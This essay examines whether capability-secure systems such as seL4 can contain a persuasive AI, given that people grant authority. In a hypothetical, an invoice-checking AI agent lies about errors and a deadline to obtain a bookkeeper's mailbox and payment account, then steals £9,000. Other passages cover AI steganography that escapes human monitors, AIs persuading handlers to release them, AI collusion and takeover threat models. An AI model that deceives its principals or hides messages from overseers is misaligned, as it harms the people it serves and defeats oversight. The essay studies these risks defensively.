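# Persuaded Grants of Authority: People as the Weak Point of Capability-Secure Systems Facing Persuasive AI

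## What capability security guarantees and where people enter

In a capability-secure computer system, a program can use a resource, such as a file, a network connection or a payment account, only if it holds a *capability* to that resource. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. One system that uses it today is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the innermost program of a computer, which controls what all the others may do) for machines where security or safety is critical.

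A capability-secure system lets a program use only what it has been given, however clever the program is, but it does not determine which *grants* people should make. A grant is an act by which a holder of authority passes some of it to another, and an attacker may talk the holder into a bad one. Such a *persuaded grant* breaks none of the system's rules. The attacker can obtain one through persuasion in the strict sense, which changes a person's mind with reasons they can inspect, or through manipulation, which bypasses or exploits their judgement. AI agents make the problem more pressing because they can both run code against a system and talk to the people who control it.

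### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The classic argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), recounts how the company had lost its billing information about eleven years earlier, although every program had stayed within its permissions. It happened like this:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers could type the name of a file to receive optional debugging output.
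2. The engineers wanted to know which features of the programming language customers used. They changed the compiler so that it wrote statistics to a file, (SYSX)STAT, and built that name into the program.
3. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write files in its own directory.
4. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL.
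5. A customer who had come to know that name typed it as the destination for the debugging output.
6. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found the licence and allowed it, and debugging text replaced the billing records.

It is hard to say what the compiler should have done. It could not refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse to write to SYSX either, because some people had legitimate access to that directory, and a check for the name (SYSX)BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct until somebody added the licence, and discovering the problem would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last time Hardy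 wrote them down, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not state which one it was using for which file. A *confused deputy* is a holder of authority who ends up using it for someone with no right to the result. Tymshare tried letting the compiler "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before each request. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting.

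With capabilities, the engineers would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file and for nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging output would have supplied a second capability, for the output file, and the compiler would have used it to write the output. The customer could not have sent that output to the billing file without a capability to write there, which the customer did not have. Typing "(SYSX)BILL" would have achieved nothing because the compiler would no longer have accepted file names, so nobody would have had to foresee the attack or write a check against it.

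The fault remained possible after timesharing. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) describes a modern C compiler that runs with raised privileges so that it can write to a system log. If a malicious user names the password file as the output file, the compiler overwrites the passwords with whatever the user has prepared, unless its programmers were very careful.

### Ambient authority

Windows, macOS and Linux control access mainly by *access control lists*. For each resource, the system keeps a list of who may do what with it, and when a program asks to open a file, the system checks that file's list for the account the program runs under. A program can therefore generally do whatever its user can do. Authority that a program has because of who runs it, and not because someone granted it for the task, is called *ambient authority*. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and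 Shapiro compare it to doors without keys that open when the right person walks up.

An ordinary system gives a program the same access whatever its task. A game of solitaire needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for saved games. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) points out that the game can also search the player's email and sell what it finds, without exploiting a bug.

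Two Unix commands for copying a file show both approaches. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell gives `cp` two file names as text. The program has to find and open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might have named. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and gives `cat` the open connections, which are all the authority the job requires. On Unix, `cat` still runs with the user's full rights, but it doesn't need them, and a capability system would take them away.

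### How authority spreads

*What Are Capabilities?* (Habitat Chronicles, 2017) lists three ways a program in a capability system can get a capability: creation, endowment and transfer. A program that creates a resource receives a capability to it. A program may also start with capabilities its creator gave it. Otherwise, an existing holder must transfer the capability, which requires having a way to reach the recipient and choosing to send it. Neither the recipient nor anyone else can force the transfer.

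Miller and Shapiro summarize the guarantee of capability security as "only connectivity begets connectivity". A system can be drawn with every program and resource as a point, and every capability as an arrow from its holder to the thing it opens. A new arrow can join two existing points only if some path already connects them, so no sequence of transfers can connect two parts of the drawing that have no path between them. An engineer can therefore trace the arrows to find the most that a program could ever obtain, without reading its code.

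The arrows show *permissions*, meaning what each program may do directly. *Authority* is wider and covers everything a program or person can cause to happen, directly or through others. In an example from Miller and Shapiro, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he gains authority to read the file, though his permissions have not changed. Whether that happens depends on how Alice behaves. From the arrows alone, an analyst can rule out Bob gaining authority if there is no path, but can otherwise conclude only that he might gain it.

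A holder can also pass on a weaker version of a capability, which is called *attenuation*. Someone with full rights to a file might write a go-between program that only answers requests to read it, and then hand over a capability to that program. The recipient can then read the file but do nothing else to it.

*Revocation* means withdrawing a capability after granting it. Suppose Alice gives Bob access to a calendar through a forwarder, a program that relays his requests, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. When she uses the switch, Bob still holds his token, but it no longer works. Miller and colleagues note that it also stops working for anyone Bob has passed it to. David Redell published this design in 1974.

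### Why a cleverer attacker gets no further

These rules apply regardless of what a program is trying to do or how well it plans. When we trace arrows, we assume that every program is hostile and will try every move open to it. A brilliant program has the same moves as a stupid one, so if the tracing shows that a program cannot gain access to something, greater intelligence will not change that.

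*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) gives a machine-checked proof of two properties of the seL4 kernel, and the results carry down to its C code. Integrity means that a component can change only what it has authority to change, and authority confinement means that it cannot end up with more authority than a stated policy allows. The proof scripts run to 10,500 lines and took about ten person-months. The result is useful because it limits a component's behaviour without anyone having to examine the component's code. An example from the paper is a guest copy of Linux, which has millions of lines, too many to verify.

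An autonomous Boeing helicopter provides practical evidence too. Engineers moved its mission computer onto seL4 and split the software into separate components. According to Heiser, professional penetration testers working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, had easily hacked the original system. In the rebuilt system, they could do as they liked inside the Linux component that ran the camera, but could not break out of it.

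The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware, start-up code and assembly code are correct and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. They do not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations.

They also leave out any component with enough authority to break the confinement by itself. Sewell and colleagues work through the example of a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different secrecy levels and must never let information pass between the networks. A large Linux component does the routing and has access to only one network during its lifetime. A small component, the router manager, sets up the routing and has access to everything. The theorem covers the Linux component but not the router manager, so the engineers have to examine the router manager's actual behavior and show that it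 does not abuse its access.

A person who holds capabilities and can pass them on is in the same position as the router manager, but has no code that anyone can inspect. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4* (2010), deny that their proof makes the kernel secure for any purpose, because security is "a whole-system question, including the system's human components".

### A mailbox and a payment account

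Suppose a bookkeeper works for a small firm, which is her *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf she acts. She holds one capability to the firm's mailbox and another to its payment account. An AI agent helps her check invoices. It holds one capability to read the invoice folder and another to exchange text with her in a chat window. It has no capability to the mailbox or the account, and no connection to any other program. The whole system is capability-secure.

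There is a good deal that the agent cannot do:

- It cannot read or send mail, see the balance or make a payment. Each of these operations starts with a program presenting a capability, and the agent has none to present.
- It gains nothing by learning the mailbox's address or the account number. Those are names, and in this system a name opens nothing.
- It cannot manufacture the missing tokens. If it were able to create a mailbox, it would receive a capability to the new mailbox and not to the firm's.
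- It cannot reach into the programs that hold the bookkeeper's capabilities and copy them out.
- It cannot turn its right to read invoices into a right to alter them.

All of this stays true if someone replaces the agent with a far more capable one.

The agent now tells the bookkeeper that three invoices do not match the ledger, and that the suppliers have probably emailed corrections, which it could find if it could see the mailbox. It adds that one supplier will stop deliveries at five o'clock unless it is paid £9,000, and offers to pay once it has found the right bank details, if she lets it use the payment account. In fact the invoices are in order and there is no deadline. The bookkeeper is busy and the request resembles others that turned out well, so she selects the mailbox and the payment account and presses "share". The agent reads the mail and sends £9,000 to an account that belongs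 to no supplier.

| Rule of the system | What happened |
|---|---|
| The giver must hold the capability | The bookkeeper held both |
| The giver must be able to reach the recipient | The chat window connected them |
| The giver must choose to pass it on | She selected both items and pressed the button herself |
| Nobody may forge a token | The system issued the tokens that the agent received |
| Every operation needs a capability with sufficient rights | The agent presented a valid one each time |

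The table does not record her reasons. If the invoices had really been wrong and the deadline real, she would have pressed the same button and the system would have issued the same tokens. The honest and dishonest cases differ in whether the agent's messages were true, which no arrangement of capabilities records.

This outcome is consistent with the theory. An engineer who had traced the arrows beforehand would have found a path from the agent through the chat window to the bookkeeper, and from her to the mailbox and the account, and so would have known that the agent might gain access to both. The seL4 proof is stricter, since it treats two components as one whenever a channel between them can carry capabilities.

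Stopping the chat window from carrying capabilities would not be enough either, because the agent could write that a supplier has changed banks and ask the bookkeeper to make the payment herself. The money would go without a token changing hands or any change to her permissions or the agent's, and this time the confused deputy would be a person. Attenuating the capability she passed on, with a £500 limit, would have capped the loss at £500 unless the agent also talked her into raising the limit. Revoking it the next morning would prevent further payments, but it would not recover the money or erase what the agent's operator had learned from the mail.

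Security specialists use the term *social engineering* for gaining access by influencing people instead of breaking software, a practice much older than AI. The US standards agency NIST defines it more narrowly in its glossary, as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password, that can help an attacker. The bookkeeper revealed no secret, so her case doesn't strictly fit NIST's definition, but it is still social engineering in the broader sense. *Phishing* is social engineering through messages that pose as something trusted. NIST mentions bogus emails that ask for information or direct the reader to a fake website.

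Both are common. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 62% of data breaches involved a human element. That figure includes user error, so it is only an upper limit on the share in which someone deceived or persuaded a person. Attacks are also becoming more conversational. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes attackers increasingly using voice and other mobile techniques to catch people in the middle of the working day.

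Against attackers like these, a capability system can reduce how much authority any one mistake gives away, but the same people still decide what to grant. It is an open question how well its guarantee would still protect against *superhuman persuasion*, meaning influence over people that is clearly stronger than that of the best human persuaders.

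## The case for capability security as the foundation

Mark Miller, a co-author of two of the capability papers described above, is also a leading advocate of capability security as a defence against advanced AI. The fullest version of the argument is in *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), which updates a book that Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann had published online. Duettmann manages the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit that gives grants for work on AI. The three want a world in which an AI with the wrong goals can get what it needs only from people and programs that agree to supply it, whereas many AI safety researchers hope to give a powerful AI the right goals.

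Their argument has four steps:

1. The main danger from a powerful AI is that it will take things, or do things to people, without their agreement.
2. Capability security can prevent this on computers, however intelligent the AI is.
3. An AI that can't take what it wants has to deal with others, who can refuse.
4. If there are many such parties, with different goals and none big enough to dominate, they can keep one another in check.

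### From taking to trading

The first step rests on a view of how people already live with things more capable than themselves. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, an earlier paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, describes civilization as a network of people, institutions and programs that make requests of one another. It counts companies and states as superintelligences of a kind, because they can do far more than any individual. People mostly cope with them because most dealings are voluntary, and people take part only when they expect to benefit. In the paper's view, voluntary dealing moves the world, though imperfectly, toward changes that economists call *Pareto-preferred*, which make someone better off and no one worse off.

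This doesn't require anyone to settle what is good for everybody. The authors consider that a large advantage over designing an AI with ideal goals, because philosophers have argued about such questions for thousands of years and may not agree before the technology arrives.

Voluntary dealing ends when one party can take what it wants. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the original version of the book's AI chapter, discusses a scenario from the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI starts by exploiting holes in computer security. It takes over most of the world's computers, runs millions or billions of copies of itself, and uses their computing power to become more intelligent. It might then develop weapons or manipulate world leaders. If the break-in fails, the AI doesn't get the computing power that much of the rest of the scenario depends on. But it doesn't need a break-in to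 blackmail leaders or promise them future power.

The second step depends on a difference between software and physical barriers. Enough force can break through any physical barrier, but an attacker on a network can only send bits, and a correctly built system does nothing with them that its rules do not allow. Peterson and colleagues conclude that a formally secure system will stay secure when human-level AI arrives. Engineers could therefore finish this part of the defence before the AI exists, without knowing when it will come or what goals it will have.

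The authors model the last two steps on the US Constitution. Its designers gave each official limited powers and set institutions against one another, which made government slower but helped to prevent tyranny. The authors likewise want many AI systems working for different people, so that each one's ambitions conflict with the interests of the rest. They also think this arrangement is safer to build than a single all-powerful AI, because a government that believes a rival is about to gain control of such an AI has a reason to attack first, even if the belief is false.

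Computer security does not guarantee many parties of similar strength. An AI might come to dominate by trading well, without breaking into anything. Peterson and colleagues also expect human skills to lose most of their economic value once machines surpass them, which would leave people with little to trade. Their remedy is to give everyone a tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space. The third and fourth steps therefore rely on political arrangements that no operating system can provide.

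### How much of the foundation exists

The second step has the best evidence. Heiser (2026) describes seL4 as the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct, and says that no other kernel's verification yet rivals it in breadth and depth. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft completed a proof that, on AArch64, the 64-bit version of the Arm processor design, the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorisation. With the earlier proofs of correctness and integrity, this completes the case for isolation between applications on that design, subject to the usual assumptions about hardware and start-up code. Some code remains outside the scope of the proofs, and according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers devoted release 17.0.0 mainly to auditing such code and fixing unverified configurations.

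Ordinary systems are in a much worse state. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated search for flaws in the Linux kernel that would let someone with limited access to a machine gain much greater control over it. In one run, the company's AI confirmed 948 such flaws for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. The run also produced patches, so these searches help defenders too, but an attacker with a comparable model would need to find only one unpatched flaw.

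Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. The obstacle is the trillions of dollars' worth of software already built on other foundations. By their account, a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than the insecure alternative is unlikely to spread. They propose a "genetic takeover", in which a new system grows inside the old one and eventually displaces it, much as personal computers displaced mainframes. Running Linux inside a confined component of seL4 is one way to begin.

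### Does the AI need to persuade anyone?

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that secure hardware might not be enough to contain a superintelligent AI, because the AI might persuade its handlers to let it out even if it ran on an isolated computer and could communicate only by text. Peterson and colleagues reply that they can't rule this out, but that "this degree of human gullibility does not seem plausible to us". They give no evidence for that judgement, but they suggest that experiments could help measure the danger before such an AI exists.

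Duettmann gave a stronger reply in 2023, in the first part of the series *How security and cryptography can aid AI safety*. An AI has to bribe, blackmail or trick somebody into releasing it only if it can't get out by itself, and today's software and hardware have so many weaknesses that it might not need human help. People who worry about an AI talking its way out are therefore assuming better computer security than anyone has. Duettmann suggests treating such security as a necessary condition for AI safety that the world does not yet meet.

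This is persuasive as advice about what to work on first. Training people to resist persuasion does little good if an AI can bypass them through a software vulnerability. Replacing the world's software will also take a long time, so there is a case for starting well before the most dangerous systems arrive. The Linux results make that case stronger than it was in 2023.

But the reply doesn't show that manipulation would stop mattering once the machines were secure. Confinement works only if the machines resist attack and the people resist manipulation. Duettmann shows that the machines would probably fail today, but not whether the people would. Better security could even make people a more important target, because attackers tend to choose the easier way in, and patching software makes it harder to break into without making anyone harder to persuade.

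Attackers also deceive people while software still has many vulnerabilities, so it would be odd to treat deception as a problem for later, and Duettmann doesn't. The second part of the series, *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, argues that an app that is secure in theory cannot be secure in practice if its users don't understand the consequences of their actions. The book acknowledges that phishing can obtain capabilities as well as passwords.

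Manipulation also complicates the idea of voluntary dealing. In the third part, *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, Duettmann compares requests between programs to requests between people. A program in a capability system carries out a request only if its own code allows it, so one could say that the program consents. Among people, the corresponding norm is *informed* consent. The bookkeeper who shared the mailbox and payment account consented as a program does, but her consent was not informed because the agent lied to her. Even honest trades with a much more intelligent AI might not be good for people, as critics of this approach argue.

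### Six ways to control an agent

Peterson and colleagues do not expect permissions alone to be enough. Economists study how a principal can get an agent to act in the principal's interests when the two may want different things. Drawing on Miller and Tulloh (2016), Peterson and colleagues list six techniques for this and give each a counterpart in computing. The last column of the table below applies them to the bookkeeper's firm and its invoice-checking agent.

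| Technique | Counterpart in computing | Example at the bookkeeper's firm |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Admission control, which decides who or what gets in | Choose an agent with a good record at other firms |
| Inspect its internals | Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Have a specialist examine the agent before it starts |
| Allow certain actions | Least authority, which gives a program only the access its task requires | Let it read the invoice folder and nothing else |
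| Explain the request | Abstraction design, which defines what one program can ask of another | Tell it to report mismatches and leave corrections to staff |
| Reward cooperation | Incentives | Pay the supplier of the agent for real errors found |
| Monitor effects | Reputation feedback | Review its work and stop using it if it misbehaves |

Capability security belongs in the third row. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that it alone misses some differences between harmful actions, such as whether the agent gains by them. Two agents might hold the same right to change a file, but only one would gain by damaging it, because a buyer is waiting for the altered version. Their permissions look identical, so the firm also has to think about incentives. Peterson and colleagues hope that each technique will cover for weaknesses in the others, making the whole system strong even though each part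 can fail.

This works best when the parts fail separately, and a persuasive agent could make several fail together. Suppose the bookkeeper picks the agent because of what it says about itself, widens its permissions when it asks, and relies on its reports to learn what it did. If the agent lies and she believes it, then selection, permissions and monitoring all fail for the same reason. A colleague who independently reviews the bank statement would be a much better check, as would a permission that the bookkeeper cannot widen. All six techniques are also ways for a principal to influence an agent, and none is designed to limit the agent's influence over the principal.

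The Foresight Institute chapter gives another reason for concern about monitoring. People are fairly bad at hiding their motives because emotions such as shame tend to show, and much ordinary cooperation depends on this. An AI might not have this limitation. In an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, researchers gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft, which it was not supposed to disclose, and told it that it could talk about the weather. When someone asked whether to invest in Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers did not notice the hidden warning, but a second AI did and changed its investment advice.

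The experiment shows that a person can read every word an agent writes and still miss what the agent is doing. It is not evidence that AI can manipulate people, because one AI passed a secret to another and nobody had to be persuaded to grant authority. Duettmann et al. accept that future systems may deceive people in ways nobody can detect, and say that society will need better tools for dealing with such systems.

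### One deceived click on two systems

Least authority limits the damage even after a deception has succeeded. In Duettmann's example, a customer could give a courier a house key to collect a parcel, which would put everything in the house at risk. Handing over the parcel instead puts only the parcel at risk, even if the customer is no better at judging the courier's honesty.

The book defines the expected loss from a weakness as the probability that someone can exploit it multiplied by the damage they could then do. Persuasion increases the probability, perhaps almost to one, but least authority reduces the damage. The book represents this as a grid, with a row for every agent that might fail, a column for every valuable resource, and a shaded square wherever the agent could harm the resource. Giving an agent less access clears squares from its row. Engineers can then restrict access in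 the same way inside each program, and again inside its parts. If each round removed a ninth of the remaining shading, (8/9)⁶, or about 49%, would be left after six rounds. The book offers these figures only as an illustration, and says that real systems do worse because older software cannot be divided up in this way.

Suppose a thief posing as a supplier emails the bookkeeper to say that an invoice is overdue and will open only in the attached viewer, which the thief wrote. The bookkeeper believes the message and clicks. On an ordinary system, the viewer runs with the ambient authority of her account, whereas on a capability system her click gives it only a window on the screen and the attached invoice.

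| What the viewer tries to do | Ordinary system | Capability system |
|---|---|---|
| Read the firm's files | It can read every file her account can open | It can read the invoice that came with the email |
| Send what it reads to the thief | It can use her network connection | It has no network connection |
| Scramble files and demand a ransom | It can scramble every file she can change | It can spoil the attached invoice at most |
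| Email her contacts in her name | It can use the mail program she is logged in to | It has no capability to send mail |
| Show her false bank details | It can | It can |

She made the same mistake on both systems, and the thief was equally convincing. On the first system, the firm may lose its records, its clients' data and the use of its files, while on the second, the viewer gets only one invoice, which the thief already had. The second system limits the loss even if nobody notices the lie, which is a considerable advantage if future deceptions are too good to detect.

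The last row is the exception, because on either system the bookkeeper may pay the false account herself, as she might have done for the invoice agent.

On the capability system, the viewer could also request more access. It might display a notice saying that it must compare the invoice with earlier ones, and request the whole invoice folder, then the mailbox. Each request, which the viewer would not have needed to make on the ordinary system, gives the bookkeeper another chance to refuse or consult a colleague. The firm could also limit what any one grant allows. But if she agrees every time and nothing limits what she can pass on, the thief ends up with everything she could grant.

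## The case that persuasion defeats the guarantee

Some critics think that a sufficiently persuasive AI could always do what the thief did. If so, capability security fails against the very systems that its supporters most want to contain. These critics don't need to find any fault in the seL4 proofs. Their argument is:

1. Someone must sometimes grant valuable authority, or the system would be useless.
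2. People decide at least some of those grants.
3. A sufficiently able persuader can get people to make them.
4. So the system is no more secure against such a persuader than the people who control it.

The conclusion follows for any resource that someone within the attacker's reach can grant, but not for a resource that nobody can grant. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of breaking the software and, independently, a 5% chance of persuading the person who holds the capability. Trying both succeeds with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.95), or 33.5%. Perfect software would reduce that to 5%. If the attacker had a 90% chance of persuading the holder, perfect software would only reduce the overall risk from 93% to 90%. Verified software therefore reduces the risk a lot while people are hard to persuade, but much less once they are easy to persuade.

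Opponents reject different premises. Duettmann's courier example challenges the first premise, because the customer can hand over a parcel and keep the house key. Many tasks allow this, but some authority is valuable however a firm divides it. A firm that owes its suppliers £200,000 a month has to let somebody pay out that much, even if it splits the job among several people.

Taking decisions away from people would avoid the second premise. The firm could tell its bank to hold every payment to a new account for 24 hours, whatever the bookkeeper says. Somebody still has to set that rule, and a persuader might talk them into changing it. But if the firm set the rule before the attacker appeared, the attacker's messages can't have influenced that choice.

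The third premise has the most opponents. Peterson and colleagues find it implausible that people would be gullible enough. Designers who want to change how people grant authority think the outcome also depends on what the screen shows and how much time the person has. Supporters of AI advisers argue that someone who would give in alone might resist with good help.

### How good a persuader would have to be

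Sceptics doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible. Chess and mathematics have clear rules and allow enormous differences in skill, whereas persuasion depends on unpredictable people who resist when they sense hostility. Famous politicians typically rose to power only once or twice, so their success may have depended as much on circumstances as on talent. Evolution has had a long time to improve human persuasion, so machines may have less room to surpass people at it than at mathematics.

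The opposing argument starts with how much people differ in who can persuade them. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders are very persuasive to part of the population, and most people may be susceptible to somebody. An AI that could adapt its approach to each listener would be more persuasive overall than any one human, even if some human could do at least as well with each listener. It could also read years of someone's writing and tailor its case to them, while a politician has to give much the same speech to everybody.

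A persuasive AI can defeat the guarantee even if it fails with most people, because it needs only one person who holds the right capability and will share it. Suppose fifty employees can each grant access to a customer database, and a persuader has a 2% chance with each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Doubling the chance with each person to 4% raises the total to 87%. Sceptics point out that success in sales depends largely on finding the right audience and making many attempts, and an AI could do both with little effort.

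In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the first employee to become suspicious could warn the rest, and people, unlike unpatched software, adapt to a trick. But an AI could approach all fifty employees at once, before any warning spread.

Some writers think an AI only slightly better than human persuaders could gain great power. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took control of states using only human abilities, and an AI could support several ambitious people and concentrate on whichever of them made progress. Lenin failed for years before war created an opening, and an AI could wait too. One reply is that many others with similar ambitions failed, so these few successes are weak evidence of the odds, and that rivals also fight back.

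Obtaining a capability is a much smaller task than taking over a country. The head of an AI company would be an especially valuable target because the company's models write code that runs in many other organisations. An AI with that person's trust might be able to distribute spyware without breaking into anything. An ordinary employee with the right access might be just as useful a target. In text-only role-plays of a confined AI and its human guard, some guards agreed to let the AI out, although a game is weak evidence of how people would behave when the stakes were real.

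### People as the untested component

Machine-learning systems have two well-known weaknesses. They can make mistakes on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs someone has altered to cause an error, such as a picture that looks normal to people but that an image classifier labels wrongly. They may also perform badly under *distributional shift*, when they meet situations unlike those they learned from. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thinks human judgement probably has similar weaknesses. Dai set out the idea in two posts from December 2018, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* and *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, which the forum index *Human-AI Safety* lists.

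On this view, people may judge sensibly only within a fairly small range of situations, and nobody knows the limits of that range. Dai argues that AI designers should not start by assuming that the humans in a system are safe. The bookkeeper would then need separate scrutiny, as seL4's router manager did.

The first of Dai's two problems arises even with an AI that is trying to help. It might give people new powers faster than their moral judgement could adjust, or offer them pleasures they could not resist. It might also, at their request, produce philosophical arguments that were wrong but extremely convincing. A bad grant can likewise happen without anyone intending harm. An assistant that had learned to write compelling requests might talk the bookkeeper into sharing far more than the job required.

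Deliberate manipulation is the second problem, and Dai expects attackers to have an advantage. An attacker can easily check whether the target now believes or does what the attacker wanted, so an AI can learn from its successes and failures. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how. Cutting off all contact would work, but people would also lose everyone who could help them think.

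A capability system gives the attacker an unusually clear signal of whether persuasion worked, because the attacker either receives the token or doesn't. Sceptics answer that companies still have no good way to train persuasion at scale, since real people respond slowly and measures such as social media reach are poor substitutes. That may change, because a company that sold goods on commission could train an AI on whether customers bought them, and some of what the AI learned might carry over to requests for access.

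Critics also think that the comparison with machine learning makes people look worse than they are. Unlike a classifier, people can reason explicitly, notice that something is strange and slow down. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning check each other, but both can be wrong in the same direction, and a person can be so confident in one that they ignore the other. Dai thinks that these checks often protect people from other people but would probably fail against a much stronger attempt to exploit them. This is a plausible guess, but the analogy can't establish it, and only experiments on people can show how quickly the checks fail.

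Researchers who take the problem seriously disagree about its size. In a discussion of AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essay *decoupling deliberation from competition*, Dai suggests that more than half of the future's potential value could be lost because people reason badly or adopt bad ideas and then have their AIs make those ideas permanent. Christiano guesses about 20%, half from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid and half from harder ones. Neither figure is based on data, but Christiano considers the problem about as important as AI alignment and says it gets a tenth to a hundredth of the investment that alignment does.

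### Bribes, threats and lies

People who argue about superhuman persuasion often mean different things by it. Some picture an ordinary conversation that leaves the listener agreeing for no good reason, and they find that absurd. Others include blackmail, bribery and deception, which makes superhuman persuasion much easier to believe in. People already use these methods successfully, and an AI with access to enough private information could use them on many people at once.

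An informal experiment in 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the methods. A member of Manifold, a prediction-market site that uses play money, opened a market on whether other users could persuade the member to settle it as "yes". The member promised to try hard to settle it as "no" and put the chance of doing so at about 80%. A couple of hundred people traded in the market. Over the following month, users threatened to give the member bad ratings, sent cat pictures and pledged money to charity. One of them wrote every day, met the member in person and turned out to have a side bet with his son. The member settled the market as "yes". Donors gave about $4,000, half of which they might have given anyway.

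The result is weak evidence of how persuadable most people are, because the member had no strong reason to hold out and had invited everyone to try. It is also unclear whether the users or their money persuaded the member. If someone gives an AI $10,000 to offer as a bribe, the AI may show no special skill in handing it over. One suggestion is to measure how much persuasion an AI achieves per dollar. This would make sense for comparing AIs, but there is no agreed unit of persuasion.

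The distinction matters less for access control, because the system issues the same valid token whether the bookkeeper shares the payment account because an agent lied to her, threatened to publish her private messages or promised her £1,000. The third premise is therefore easier to defend than the claim that an AI could persuade anyone through conversation alone. The defences do differ, however. Checking the facts may expose a lie, but it doesn't prevent a bribe, because the bookkeeper already knows what she is doing. Requiring a second person's approval helps against both, unless the agent can influence that person too.

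The Manifold member also found that each side worked harder when the other did, so the pressure from people who wanted "no" partly cancelled out the pressure from people who wanted "yes". The bookkeeper lacks this protection because nobody in her chat window is arguing that she should keep the mailbox to herself.

### Trades with a superintelligence

Persuasion threatens passwords and payment accounts, and it could also spoil the voluntary deals that the argument of *Gaming the Future* depends on. A critic of the book's AI chapter replied that voluntary dealing has worked well for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, but that hasn't given them a useful place in the human economy, and humans might end up in the same position among superintelligent machines.

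The book's answer relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle shows that gains are possible, but the weaker party may still receive very little. The economic historian Gregory Clark cites Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but it would not have paid for their feed.

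The critic's main objection is that people make systematic mistakes, so a trade with a superintelligence could leave them worse off by ordinary standards even though they agreed to it. To prevent this, somebody would have to work out which trades are good for people. They would need to make common sense about human welfare precise, and also improve it, because it contradicts itself and is sometimes wrong. Researchers who want to give AI the right goals face much the same task, which voluntary exchange was supposed to make unnecessary.

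Peterson and colleagues say that voluntary dealings tend to benefit each party by that party's own standards. If those standards are what people want when they agree, then the bookkeeper benefited from giving the agent her payment account, which is absurd. If they are what people would want with full information and time to think, then someone has to determine what that is.

So the objection succeeds against the claim that voluntary exchange avoids all questions about human values. It is a weaker objection to voluntary exchange in general, because we can recognise many bad trades without a complete theory of good ones. Sending £9,000 to a thief is bad for the firm on any reasonable view. The harder cases involve a long series of trades that each look sensible, through which an AI could leave people with almost nothing while respecting everyone's property rights.

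Competition between AIs might limit such losses, because anyone who gets a bad deal can go to a rival. Even an AI with no rivals might avoid ruining people whose future work it wants. But people leave only if they realise the deal is bad, so a good enough manipulator could keep customers whom an honest rival would have served better.

The rivals might also cooperate with one another. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a reply to the book, expects AIs to have better tools for reaching agreements than people do. They might exchange concepts directly instead of putting them into words, or finish a negotiation in seconds that would take people days. The US Constitution works partly because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AIs could deal with one another voluntarily and still act towards humans like a government that nobody can check.

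### Whether a persuaded grant is voluntary

The same essay points out that it isn't obvious what counts as a voluntary interaction. We need rules about who owns what before we can tell who has consented to what. For example, some Amish communities object to the bright orange safety triangles that governments want on their buggies. Whether the requirement interferes with a voluntary way of life may depend on whether roads are private property or shared by everyone.

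A persuaded grant raises a different doubt, about how the other party influenced the decision. It is clear who held the capability and who pressed the button. If the agent persuades the bookkeeper by showing her three real errors, she has made her own choice, even if the agent is far more intelligent than she is. But if it manipulates her with an invented deadline that leaves her no time to check, her agreement is much weaker evidence of what she wanted.

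Many cases are harder to classify because they are stronger versions of things honest colleagues do. The agent might say only true things but leave out the one that would change the person's mind. It might wait until quarter to five on a Friday to ask, or spend months being pleasant so that a refusal feels rude.

Christiano sees the same difficulty in public debate. People need to talk to one another to work out what they believe, but those conversations also let them manipulate each other, and Christiano expects any solution to be messy. Dai replies that a sane civilisation would already have many people studying what should count as manipulation and how to enforce agreements against it, but that almost nobody is doing so.

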